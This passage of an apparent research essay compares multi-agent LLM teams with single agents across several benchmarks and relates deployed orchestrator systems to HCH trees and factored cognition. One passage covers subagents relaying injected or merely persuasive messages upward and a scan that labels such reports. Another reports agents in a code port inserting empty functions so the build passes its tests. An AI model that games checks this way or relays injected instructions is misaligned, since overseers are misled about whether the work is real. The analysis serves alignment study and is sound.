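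The rule was right for 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94%) on the two added benchmarks. The exception appears to be GPT-5 on software repair, which scored 65% alone and 70% in its best team. But this test compares the single agent with the best of four teams, and with 20 tasks each, one of the four will often come out ahead by luck. Someone building a system has to choose one design beforehand. Of the six models that scored below 45% alone on Terminal-Bench, two did better with a central orchestrator, two did the same and two did worse.

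The threshold may also reflect the structure of the tasks. The financial questions were both hard and divisible, while the planning tasks were easier and serial. A benchmark of easy, divisible tasks would help separate the effect of difficulty from that of structure.

The full formula has an *R*² of 0.373 on configurations held out of the fitting, so it explains about 37% of the variance in performance. With a different measure of each model's ability, this rises to 0.413. The version with four benchmarks reached 0.513, according to DAIR.AI Academy's summary, so the formula lost accuracy when it was extended to more kinds of task. Its elaborate measures of coordination add very little, since a formula with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360.

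The formula works better for choosing between designs than for predicting scores. It identified the best of the five designs for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice. But when the researchers tested three newer models on web browsing, it predicted that the hybrid design would do best for each model and was wrong all three times.

### Why Anthropic's research gain was so much larger

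The centralised team gained almost nothing on web browsing, and the best design gained 9%. Anthropic reported a 90.2% gain for its research system.

The tasks are probably the main reason. Anthropic tested its system on its own questions and says the system excels at those with many independent directions. In BrowseComp-Plus, agents have to find and combine information from several websites, and they often need one page to know what to look for on the next. On the original BrowseComp, Moonshot's swarm likewise gained only about 5% over a single agent that clears its context. Kim's financial benchmark is more like the tasks Anthropic describes, and the centralised team's 81% gain there is close to Anthropic's figure.

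The length of the jobs also matters. Kim's single agents took about seven turns on average, too few to fill a context window with clutter, while Anthropic's search for board members would take hundreds. Kim's tests therefore mostly leave out long jobs, where separate contexts should help most.

Model generation explains less of the difference, because the study included Claude Sonnet 4, the model Anthropic used for its subagents. Some newer models did benefit more. On BrowseComp-Plus, with each model's best team, Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%, though GPT-5.2 rose only from 45% to 48%. The two Gemini models' relative gains of around 40% are still less than half of Anthropic's.

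Anthropic's team also had a stronger model as the orchestrator, and Cursor uses its strong models for planning. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from one company, the centralised teams scored two to five points higher on 100 questions with the strong model as the subagents. Those differences are small, so they give Cursor little reason to change.

A research system designed to use several times as many tokens as a single agent can't perform at its best when an experimenter limits it to the single agent's budget. That limit is fair for testing whether dividing the work beats other ways of spending the same money. It is less useful to a customer who would pay four times as much for a better answer, provided that a single agent couldn't deliver that answer at the higher price.

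### A manager with a dependency graph

Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, tested a team that did spend more. Their system, CAID, has an orchestrator, called the manager, and several programming agents, called engineers. It resembles Cognition's managed Devins, but unlike Cognition, Geng and Neubig compared it with a single agent that used the same software and model.

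The manager starts by drawing a dependency graph, in which each unit of work, usually a file, has an arrow to every unit that needs it. If *V* is the set of units and *C* the set of units already completed and merged, then a unit *v* is ready when

every unit that *v* depends on is in *C*

The manager assigns a unit of work only after the files it depends on are in the shared codebase, so engineers always build on code that is already there. Files that depend on each other in a circle go to the same engineer.

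Each engineer works in a separate copy of the codebase, runs the relevant tests and submits the result. The manager merges it, updates the graph and assigns the next unit without waiting for the others, which avoids Anthropic's problem with batches. If the change conflicts with somebody else's, the engineer who submitted it has to pull in the latest code and sort it out. (Cursor gave up this arrangement for its much larger teams.)

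Geng and Neubig used two benchmarks. In Commit0-Lite, agents get tests and the skeletons of 16 Python libraries to fill in. In PaperBench, they write code to reproduce 20 research papers, and another model grades the code. CAID used four engineers for the libraries and two for the papers.

| Benchmark and model | Single agent | CAID | Gain in points | Running time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
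| PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2% | 63.3% | 6.1 | 1.2 times | 2.0 times |
| PaperBench, MiniMax 2.5 | 10.5% | 36.1% | 25.6 | 1.2 times | 2.4 times |
| PaperBench, GLM 4.7 | 38.0% | 45.4% | 7.4 | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 6.0 | 2.3 times | 4.3 times |
| Commit0-Lite, MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 14.7 | 2.5 times | 2.8 times |
| Commit0-Lite, GLM 4.7 | 42.9% | 46.5% | 3.6 | 1.6 times | 2.9 times |

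The paper's summary includes only MiniMax 2.5's gains of 25.6 and 14.7 points. Claude, the strongest of the three models, gained about 6 points on each benchmark. That is still evidence against a firm 45% threshold, because Claude alone scored above 50% on both.

MiniMax's large gain on PaperBench may partly reflect problems with the single-agent baseline. A single agent scored zero on 13 of the 20 papers. Five of those runs ended within two seconds of the one-hour mark, which strongly suggests a time limit, yet the team of agents ran for more than an hour on two of those five papers.

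CAID was slower than a single agent in all six comparisons. Its engineers work in parallel, but the manager has to explore the codebase before they can start, and it merges their finished work one piece at a time. The team also took far more steps, averaging 313 on Commit0-Lite with Claude compared with 85 for the single agent. Based on the running times, the four engineers and manager together completed steps only about 1.6 times as fast as the single agent.

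So the budgets weren't equal, and Geng and Neubig tried to correct for this by raising the single agent's limit from 100 steps to 200. Its scores barely changed, and some fell. They conclude that a single agent can't make use of more steps. This may be true, but raising the limit is a weak test because the agent often stopped before it reached the old one. On PaperBench, Claude used 67 steps on average and hit the limit on only 2 of the 20 papers. A better test would send the agent back to check and improve its work until it had used as much compute as the team.

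When the engineers shared one workspace instead of using separate copies, and the manager only told them to keep out of each other's files, Claude's score on Commit0-Lite fell from 59.1% to 56.1%. On PaperBench it fell from 63.3% to 55.5%, below the score of a single agent. The libraries in Commit0-Lite come with a file structure that shows where one job ends and the next begins, while the research papers in PaperBench don't.

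Agents that share work without a manager seem to do much worse. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* quotes the computer scientist Diyi Yang as saying that the best coding agents "lose nearly half their capability" when they work in pairs. She says this is because they lack the social skills to coordinate. CAID's engineer agents hardly need such skills, because they receive structured assignments, return code, and never negotiate with each other.

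### Two, four or eight engineers

On Commit0-Lite, four engineers did better than two, but eight did worse than four and cost more. On PaperBench, adding engineers beyond the first two raised the cost and running time but hardly changed the score.

The library simpy passed 92.1% of its tests when four engineers worked on it, but only 44.3% when eight did. With four, the manager gave each engineer different files. With eight, it ran short of separate files and assigned several engineers different functions in the same one, `events.py`, and they submitted competing versions. Each function was in principle a separate piece of work, but the engineers had to merge whole files.

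The manager also has to use a good graph to set good priorities. Two runs on another library, minitorch, had the same set-up, but one passed 8.7% of the tests and the other 34.3%. The single agent passed 17.4%. In the better run, the manager assigned an engineer to `autodiff.py`, a file that much of the library depends on. Nobody was assigned that file in the worse run, so the engineers worked on code that couldn't pass its tests. Because results from the same set-up can vary this much, a single run is weak evidence about performance on a library.

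Checking the work more carefully improved the results but took longer. On eight of the libraries, a manager that reviewed every change before merging it reached 60.2% in about an hour, while engineers who checked their own work reached 55.1% in 37 minutes.

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of agents from one to nine on two Gemini models. The older, weaker model did best with seven agents, and the stronger one did best with fewer. The researchers estimate that the total number of turns grows roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling the team more than triples the turns. This estimate averages over quite different designs, including those in which all the agents talk to each other. Turns should grow more slowly when subagents report only to an orchestrator.

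### Equal budgets for thinking

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tests the budget question more strictly. Tran and Kiela gave a single model and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes to itself before it answers. Each team's members shared that limit. One team divided the question into subtasks and solved them in parallel, and another held a debate. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

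| Thinking tokens allowed | Single model | Parallel subtasks | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 32.2% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 34.2% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.3% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 39.6% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 39.9% | 42.0% |

No design can reason much with 100 tokens. From 500 tokens upwards, the single model has the best average, and the parallel team still trails it at 10,000. This is partly because the questions can require a chain of look-ups, such as finding where the wife of a film's director was born. If a planner splits that chain into parallel pieces, the workers on later steps have to guess the earlier answers.

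Tran and Kiela also offer a mathematical reason to expect the result. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that the members of a team pass on. If the messages are made from *C*, then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Summarising a text can't add information about the answer, and it may lose some. An agent that makes perfect use of the full text will therefore do at least as well as one that reads only the messages.

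The argument is correct, but both of its conditions matter. One is that the model makes perfect use of its context, which real models don't do with long texts. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, a team that worked in sequence overtook the single model. The single model stayed ahead when they only added irrelevant sentences, which is more like the clutter from a web search. The other condition is that the messages contain nothing from outside *C*. This held in their experiment, where no agent could use tools, but it fails for a research system, whose subagents open pages that the orchestrator never sees.

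Sajjadi Mohammadabadi makes the same distinction in *PACE*. When every agent starts with the same information and can't look anything up, discussion can't add information. It can help only by using more computation, and simpler ways of using that computation often do better. In one of the audited studies, a model answered 67.0% of questions correctly by itself, 71.5% when five copies debated, and 74.7% when five copies voted without debating. Across the audit, a team beat a single quick attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared when a single model made repeated attempts.

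Most of these studies concern debate and similar methods, so they provide little evidence about splitting a task. *PACE* includes an experiment where each agent held a different part of the evidence, so discussion should have helped. The debating agents did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers. Giving agents separate information evidently isn't enough to make debate useful if the model is poor at combining that information.

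### When the single agent stops improving

A fixed token budget is unfair to a team only if the team could use additional tokens better than a single agent could. Studies disagree on whether teams can, partly because they test different tasks and teams.

*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a team of agents with a single agent on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. With the same number of model calls, their difference in performance was within the noise. The researchers then gave the team two to three times the computation, and the team and the single agent both succeeded on 73.9% of the tasks. The team's roles worked in sequence, each passing its output to the next, so the comparison tests specialisation and not parallel search.

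*EvoMAS* (2026) found the opposite on software repair. It compares a team whose design is generated and improved automatically with a single agent made to use a similar number of tokens. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one attempt by a single agent used 2.3 million tokens and solved 33.6% of the problems. Restarting the agent until it had used 29 million tokens left the score unchanged. Ten attempts, with a model choosing the best, used 40 million tokens and solved 37.8%. The team solved 42.7% with 29 million. By the rule in *PACE*, this is a real win over that baseline, because the single agent lost even with more tokens. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the team led by 7.7 points at a matched token budget.

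Kim's teams did slightly worse than a single agent on the same benchmark, but they used four standard designs with prompts that nobody had tuned for the team, while *EvoMAS* searched for a design that worked. This suggests that a good division of labour can help more than extra attempts, but that an off-the-shelf one often doesn't.

*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) reports a similar pattern for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The single agents stopped improving early, and the team's lead grew as both took more actions. A test that allowed only a few actions would have missed most of that lead. On Online-Mind2Web, whose web tasks are largely serial, using a team increased the running time because the orchestrator's calls took time and the subagents had little to do in parallel.

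## How deployed systems compare with HCH trees

In many of these teams, an orchestrator sends questions to several subagents and combines their answers. An HCH tree, in which a person answers a question by putting sub-questions to copies of himself, has the same basic structure. Researchers in AI alignment have argued for years about whether such a tree could solve hard problems, and for a long time they had little evidence beyond small experiments with people. Subagents now provide much more, but they differ from HCH trees in ways that limit how far that evidence applies.

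### Six differences

| | HCH | Deployed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Copies of one person | Language models with tools, sometimes of different strengths |
| How long each one works | No set time, though discussions usually assume minutes | From a few steps to hundreds |
| Depth of the tree | No limit | Often one to three levels below the orchestrator |
| What passes between them | A question down, an answer up | An assignment down, a report up, and often messages and files |
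| Shared memory | None in the original version | Often a file system or a codebase |
| Revising a question | The parent can ask a new copy | The parent can also correct, resume or stop the same subagent |

Hugh, the person in Christiano's definition, has only his own knowledge and a machine that answers his sub-questions. A deployed subagent can also search the web and run programs, so it can find facts that no agent above it had. The machine's answers come from exact copies of Hugh, whereas Cursor uses cheap models as workers under an expensive planner model.

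The definition doesn't limit how long Hugh may think. Discussions usually give him a few minutes, partly because developers training a model to imitate a person can collect many examples of ten minutes' work but hardly any of ten years' work, as a comment on *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) explains. Companies that sell agents don't depend on such examples, and OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* describes infrastructure that keeps agents running for days.

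Christiano's tree has no depth limit, while products set very different limits on how deeply subagents can nest. The table gives the default limits from the companies' documentation in the second half of 2026, except for Codex, whose defaults date from June.

| Product | Levels of subagents | Subagents at once |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 |
| OpenClaw, an open-source assistant | 5 | 5 under each agent |
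| OpenAI's Responses API | No fixed limit | 3 |

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* suggests nesting for a reviewer that starts a separate agent to verify each problem it finds. Claude Code users can change the number of levels or turn nesting off. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* gives five levels as both the default and the maximum. If every agent above the lowest level had five children, the tree would contain 3,905 subagents.

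The number of agents that can run at once limits a tree's speed, however deep the tree is. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, the guide to the Responses API feature, recommends the default of three active subagents for most work. With the orchestrator, that makes four agents, so the tree can work at most four times as fast as one agent. In Cursor's editor, a subagent can start others, but for months this failed in the command-line version. In a support thread, *Nested subagent could not be spawned in cli*, Cursor's staff suggested that the orchestrator assign every task itself.

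Hugh also decides for himself when to delegate. In ChatGPT Work, OpenAI lets the model do this only at the highest setting, Ultra, and asks users at other settings to request subagents.

In HCH, a sub-question goes to a copy of Hugh that has his character and knowledge but no memory of the task he is working on. Most Claude Code subagents likewise start without the conversation and rely on a message that summarises the task. The exception is a fork, which inherits the whole conversation. A fork therefore has context that explains why the answer is needed, which Hugh's copies lack, but it also inherits any clutter or mistaken assumptions.

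In the original HCH, Hugh can ask a better question after reading an answer, but a new copy will answer it. A Claude Code subagent, by contrast, can resume with its full history, including its tool results and reasoning. OpenAI's orchestrators can send a running subagent a message, give it another task or interrupt it. Christiano later described "strong HCH", in which the copies can communicate and use a shared memory. He has since used "HCH" for this version, although many other people still mean the original. Most products are closer to strong HCH, except that their size is limited.

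### Long chains in shallow trees

The depth of a task tree is the number of levels of delegation, while serial depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another. Serial depth can be much larger than tree depth, because an agent chooses each step after seeing the result of the last. For example, a subagent that takes 300 steps is a single node in the tree but a chain of 300 serial steps.

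Suppose every agent in a tree takes *s* steps of its own and sends out its sub-questions in *r* rounds, waiting for each round before it starts the next. With *L* levels below the top, the serial depth is

*D*(0) = *s*, and *D*(*L*) = *s* + *r* × *D*(*L* − 1)

| Levels below the top | Own steps per agent | Rounds of questions | Serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1 | 600 |
| 1 | 300 | 3 | 1,200 |
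| 10 | 2 | 1 | 22 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 4,094 |

The first two rows resemble deployed products, with one level of subagents that each take many steps. The third row is an HCH tree in which each person takes one step to ask all their questions and another to answer. It has ten times as many levels as the products, but its longest chain of steps is much shorter.

In the last row, everyone asks a question, waits for the answer and then asks another. The delay now doubles at every level, because each person waits for two smaller trees to finish, one after the other. An HCH tree can thus be extremely slow even if nobody in it thinks for long.

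### Dependencies through a shared codebase

In the original HCH, an answer depends only on the question and on the person answering it. The order in which siblings answer doesn't matter, and a checker can judge an answer from the question and the sub-answers.

Unlike siblings in an HCH tree, agents that share a codebase can use each other's work directly. Suppose an orchestrator starts three agents. At minute 10, the first writes a function that formats dates. At minute 20, the second finds the function and uses it for an invoice page. At minute 30, the third writes a test for that page. A diagram of who delegated to whom would show three unconnected siblings, even though the second agent's work depended on the first's and the third's depended on the second's. If the second agent had looked at minute 5, it would have found no function and probably written its own.

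A complete diagram needs an arrow from each change to every later step that reads it. With these arrows, the diagram is no longer a tree, and its longest chain of dependent steps may cross between branches many times. The manager in Geng and Neubig's CAID tries to map these dependencies before the work starts, but it can include only the ones it foresees.

The Agents API has this kind of shared memory by design. According to OpenAI's guide to the product, *Multi-agent*, the coordinator and its subagents use one file system, and agents that edit the same files must coordinate their changes. OpenAI advises keeping dependent steps with the main agent. Claude Code can instead give a subagent a separate copy of the codebase, which delays most of the interaction until somebody merges the changes.

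Shared memory saves agents a lot of work, because they can reuse what another agent has already established. In the original HCH, if a million copies of Hugh face the same sub-question, each answers it from scratch.

### Trading time for size

Almost any sequential task can be made shallow if the tree can grow without limit. Suppose a process has a 10-bit state, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and a fixed rule turns each state into the next. The task is to determine whether the process, starting from state *A*, reaches state *B* after 1,024 steps.

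To find where a process ends up after 1,024 steps, one agent can apply the rule 1,024 times. The agent at the top of a tree could instead ask where the process is after 512 steps, and then where it goes in the next 512. If every agent below splits its question the same way, the tree has 10 levels and 1,024 leaves, but it saves no time, because the second question depends on the first answer. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, a 2018 paper by Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei, used this kind of split for one of its test problems, finding where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle. The paper proposed training a model to predict the answers that a small tree of its own copies would give, then building the next tree from the trained model. After enough training, the model can answer each half directly, without splitting it further. In the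 experiments, a short program took the person's place, and the researchers had chosen problems that were easy to split.

To ask about both halves at once, without training, the tree has to do without knowing the midpoint. It can try all of them:

1. If the number of steps *T* is 1, apply the rule to the starting state and check the result.
2. Otherwise, for every possible midpoint *M*, ask two questions at the same time. Does the process get from *A* to *M* in *T*/2 steps? Does it get from *M* to *B* in *T*/2 steps?
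3. Answer yes if both answers are yes for some midpoint.

Each question leads to 2 × 1,024 = 2¹¹ smaller ones. The number of steps falls from 1,024 to 1 in ten halvings, so the tree has 10 levels and

(2¹¹)¹⁰ = 2¹¹⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³³ leaves

A billion agents that each checked a billion leaves a second would need about 41 million years. The computer scientist Walter Savitch used the same method in 1970 to save memory rather than time. For states of *n* bits, the tree has *T* to the power *n* + 1 leaves.

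The tree can also stop halving early and let an agent at each leaf run the remaining steps in order.

| Halvings | Leaves | Steps in sequence at each leaf | Total steps at the leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 2,048 | 512 | About 1 million |
| 2 | About 4.2 million | 256 | About 1.1 billion |
| 10 | 2¹¹⁰ | 1 | 2¹¹⁰ |

Every time the tree halves the running time, it multiplies the total work by 1,024. These figures leave out the time to combine the answers, and nobody can read 2,048 answers in a moment. If each person asks only two questions, splitting the midpoints into smaller and smaller groups, the tree has 110 levels, which is still far below 1,024.

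Nearly all of this work is repetition. With only 1,024 possible starts, 1,024 possible ends and 11 possible lengths, there are about 11.5 million different questions. If agents shared a record of the answers, they could answer each question just once. That saving depends on the state being tiny. A 100-bit state gives 2²⁰⁰ pairs of start and end for every length, and 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of ordinary text, whereas the state of a programming project is a whole codebase.

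Useful parallel work therefore depends on some structure that narrows the choice of midpoints. If a planner can name two good candidates each time, the tree has 4¹⁰ leaves, about a million. If it always names the right one, the tree has only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, as many as there are sequential steps, and they can all run at once. A programmer who settles an interface in advance is more or less naming the right midpoint, because one agent can work towards the interface while another starts from it. Sumner's porting guide served the same purpose for hundreds of files.

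Some processes, such as cryptographic hash functions, are designed to scramble their state at every step, which leaves no way to infer the state at the midpoint. A team can either run the steps in order or use an enormous tree. Real tasks usually have more structure, though it can be hard to find. Carlini's agents had to fix the kernel's faults one after another until they could use GCC to find many at once. The teams in the PlanCraft tests had no comparable shortcut, and dividing the work reduced their performance.

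Christiano defined HCH as having as many copies as it needs, so the theory allows for 2¹¹⁰ of them. Any tree that people can build will have far fewer, which is a serious objection to assuming that it will handle whatever the theoretical tree could.

### Ten minutes on somebody else's problem

The research organisation Ought spent several years testing whether such trees could be moderately sized. Its hypothesis, factored cognition, was that people can solve complex problems by repeatedly splitting them into self-contained pieces, each of which somebody can solve without knowing the wider task. For example, a helper working on one piece of a physics problem wouldn't have to know that the problem concerned physics.

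Ought's *Factored Cognition* lists a project in which programmers worked in relay from September to November 2018. The problems came from Project Euler, a website, and required both some mathematics and a working program. One was to find how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first programmer had ten minutes with the problem, then the next took over the notes and code for ten minutes, and so on until someone found the answer.

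Working in relays, 103 programmers started 40 problems and solved four. They worked for a total of 48 hours, or 12 hours per solution, while Goldhaber and Evans estimate that one of their players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. However, the average problem got only 72 minutes of work, so many of the relays ended early, and the players were new to the method. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays by inexperienced players are probably less efficient.

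In the longest chain, which had 41 players, a single faulty line of code survived to the end because nobody could find it in ten minutes. One participant sometimes spent a whole turn reading a ten-page document. They made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which requires no knowledge of the rest of the problem.

A relay is a chain, not a tree, and it saves no time even when it works. In 2019, Ought moved on to Mosaic, software that let people split a question into a tree and showed each participant only one node. In another experiment, Ought divided the judging of arguments about film reviews among participants. Those who saw only one step of an argument could identify some bad arguments, because a false claim often needed an implausible step.

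Errors also accumulated when early language models solved problems in steps. The research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with nested brackets. At one level of nesting, the model got 66% right when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. At three levels, it got 17% and just under 2%. Splitting the problem helped each time, but accuracy still fell with deeper nesting because every step had to be right.

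### The infinite bureaucracy

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought the relay's failure was entirely predictable. In 2022, in what he admitted was an uncharitable rant, he called HCH an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that large organisations work badly even though most people in them are decent and want to help, because good coordinators and clean divisions between jobs are scarce. His example was a contract drawn up by a business owner, who knows what the business needs, and a lawyer, who knows the law. An owner who was also an expert in contracts would usually write a better one.

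Wentworth accepts that some work divides well. Production lines and competitive markets depend on it. But a plan that relies on splitting problems to make AI safe has to split nearly all of them, and then every sub-problem, and a single piece that won't split can make the plan fail.

He also worries that people will pass persuasive messages up the tree whether or not they are true. Somebody far down might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. In a huge tree there will be many such messages, and the most persuasive will reach the top. Products already face a crude form of this problem, because a subagent may read a web page containing instructions meant for the orchestrator. Anthropic's Claude Code scans each report for text that imitates the system's own messages, and labels the report as a subagent's words, with no authority from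 the user. The scan doesn't check whether the content is true or malicious, so it wouldn't stop a merely convincing falsehood.

Wei Dai, who is sceptical of HCH, noted that economists attribute many of organisations' failings to people's conflicting interests. The copies of one person in an HCH tree would have much less reason than a company's employees to distort information or compete for credit. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups of about twenty people who shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

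Rohin Shah, who had predicted the relay's poor result, argued that a company must teach its working methods to every employee, while developers who use one model everywhere need to work them out only once. He said these developers can therefore use much more elaborate methods. Wentworth accepted this point but said the methods should then be central to the proposal and people should test them. Shah also said he would have expected more from the relay if each player had had half an hour.

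Cursor's SQLite runs are close to the test that Wentworth asked for, and they support each side on a different point. The agents in the old Grok 4.5 run were copies of one model with a single goal and no careers to advance, but their merge conflicts still got out of control, so a shared goal was not enough, as Wentworth had said. The new system is good evidence for Shah's reply. It used the same model and had far fewer conflicts. It differed mainly in its rules about who decides what and how agents record their decisions, and every agent got those rules at no extra effort.

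Much less of the evidence bears on Ought's original hypothesis, because deployed agents rarely work on small, self-contained pieces. Carlini's compiler is the closest example of a successful relay. Each session started with only the notes and code from earlier ones. But an average session wrote about 70,000 tokens, as much text as a short novel, and could open any file in the project. The agents could also use failing tests to decide what to do next, while the relay players had only one another's notes. Wentworth himself said he would be a lot more optimistic about a society of copies that could run experiments.

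An engineer who took his side described teams in which ten people had to explain things to one another constantly, until each understood much of what the others knew. He thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have failed, because a problem with a laser can sometimes be solved in the software. Developers of agents seem to have reached a similar conclusion. They have given agents longer sessions and added design documents, porting guides and shared notes, all of which make the agents' knowledge overlap more. The systems that work best split the work into quite small parts but keep much more of the understanding shared, whereas HCH with ten-minute nodes would have to split up the understanding too.

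### Recursive Language Models

The research design in *Recursive Language Models* (2025), by Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab, is closer to HCH than most products are. It stores a very long text as a variable in a programming environment, outside the model's context window. The model writes code to search and split the text, and it can ask a language model a question about any piece. The answer comes back as another variable. Each call gets a limited question and a limited text, much like a copy of Hugh, and from the outside the process looks like one model answering one question.

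The main experiments went only one level deep, so they reveal little about deep trees. The design suits tasks where the text contains all the necessary information from the start, and it doesn't remove any of the dependencies between questions. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a related design that gives the pieces of a long document to subagents. Vaughan calls Codex's default of one level conservative by comparison.

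### Human judgement at every node

A comment on the relay experiment distinguishes two questions about trees of helpers. The first is whether they can compete with AI systems built in other ways, and the second is whether they still do what the person at the top wants as they grow. Factored cognition concerns only the first question, as does nearly all the evidence from deployed systems.

Christiano's hope for the second depends on who is answering. In an HCH tree, Hugh decides at every node what to ask, which answer to believe and when to refuse. If he is careful and well-meaning, every decision in the tree is one such a person would make. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano presents this as the best case, which requires the person to be "suitably prudent and wise". He also notes that the more guarded Hugh is, the more likely the tree is to reflect his interests, but the less it can do.

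Critics doubt that even a perfect HCH would be trustworthy. Someone who is trustworthy for ten minutes in an ordinary job might not be when millions of copies of them together hold enormous power. A copy of Hugh might also deceive the person at the top if Hugh would think a lie justified in that situation.

The argument doesn't apply to deployed systems, because no particular person's judgement is at the nodes. Developers train language models on a lot of human writing, but then use reinforcement learning to make them better at getting results. By the end of swarm training, Moonshot was rewarding its orchestrator only for the final outcome. Christiano defined a variant of HCH for reinforcement learning, in which a person scores each answer after consulting the same system for help, but a test suite or a model that grades answers against a fixed list doesn't fill that person's role.

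The Bun port shows how success at a task can hide the difference. Some of Sumner's agents put in empty functions to make the program compile, which a programmer who cared about it would be unlikely to do. The finished port passed every test, but those tests check only the program's behavior, so they don't show whether the agents would make acceptable choices on a job without tests.

People still make judgements in these systems, mostly near the top. Sumner checked the shared rules for the port himself, but models decided how to translate each file, and other models decided whether each translation was good enough.
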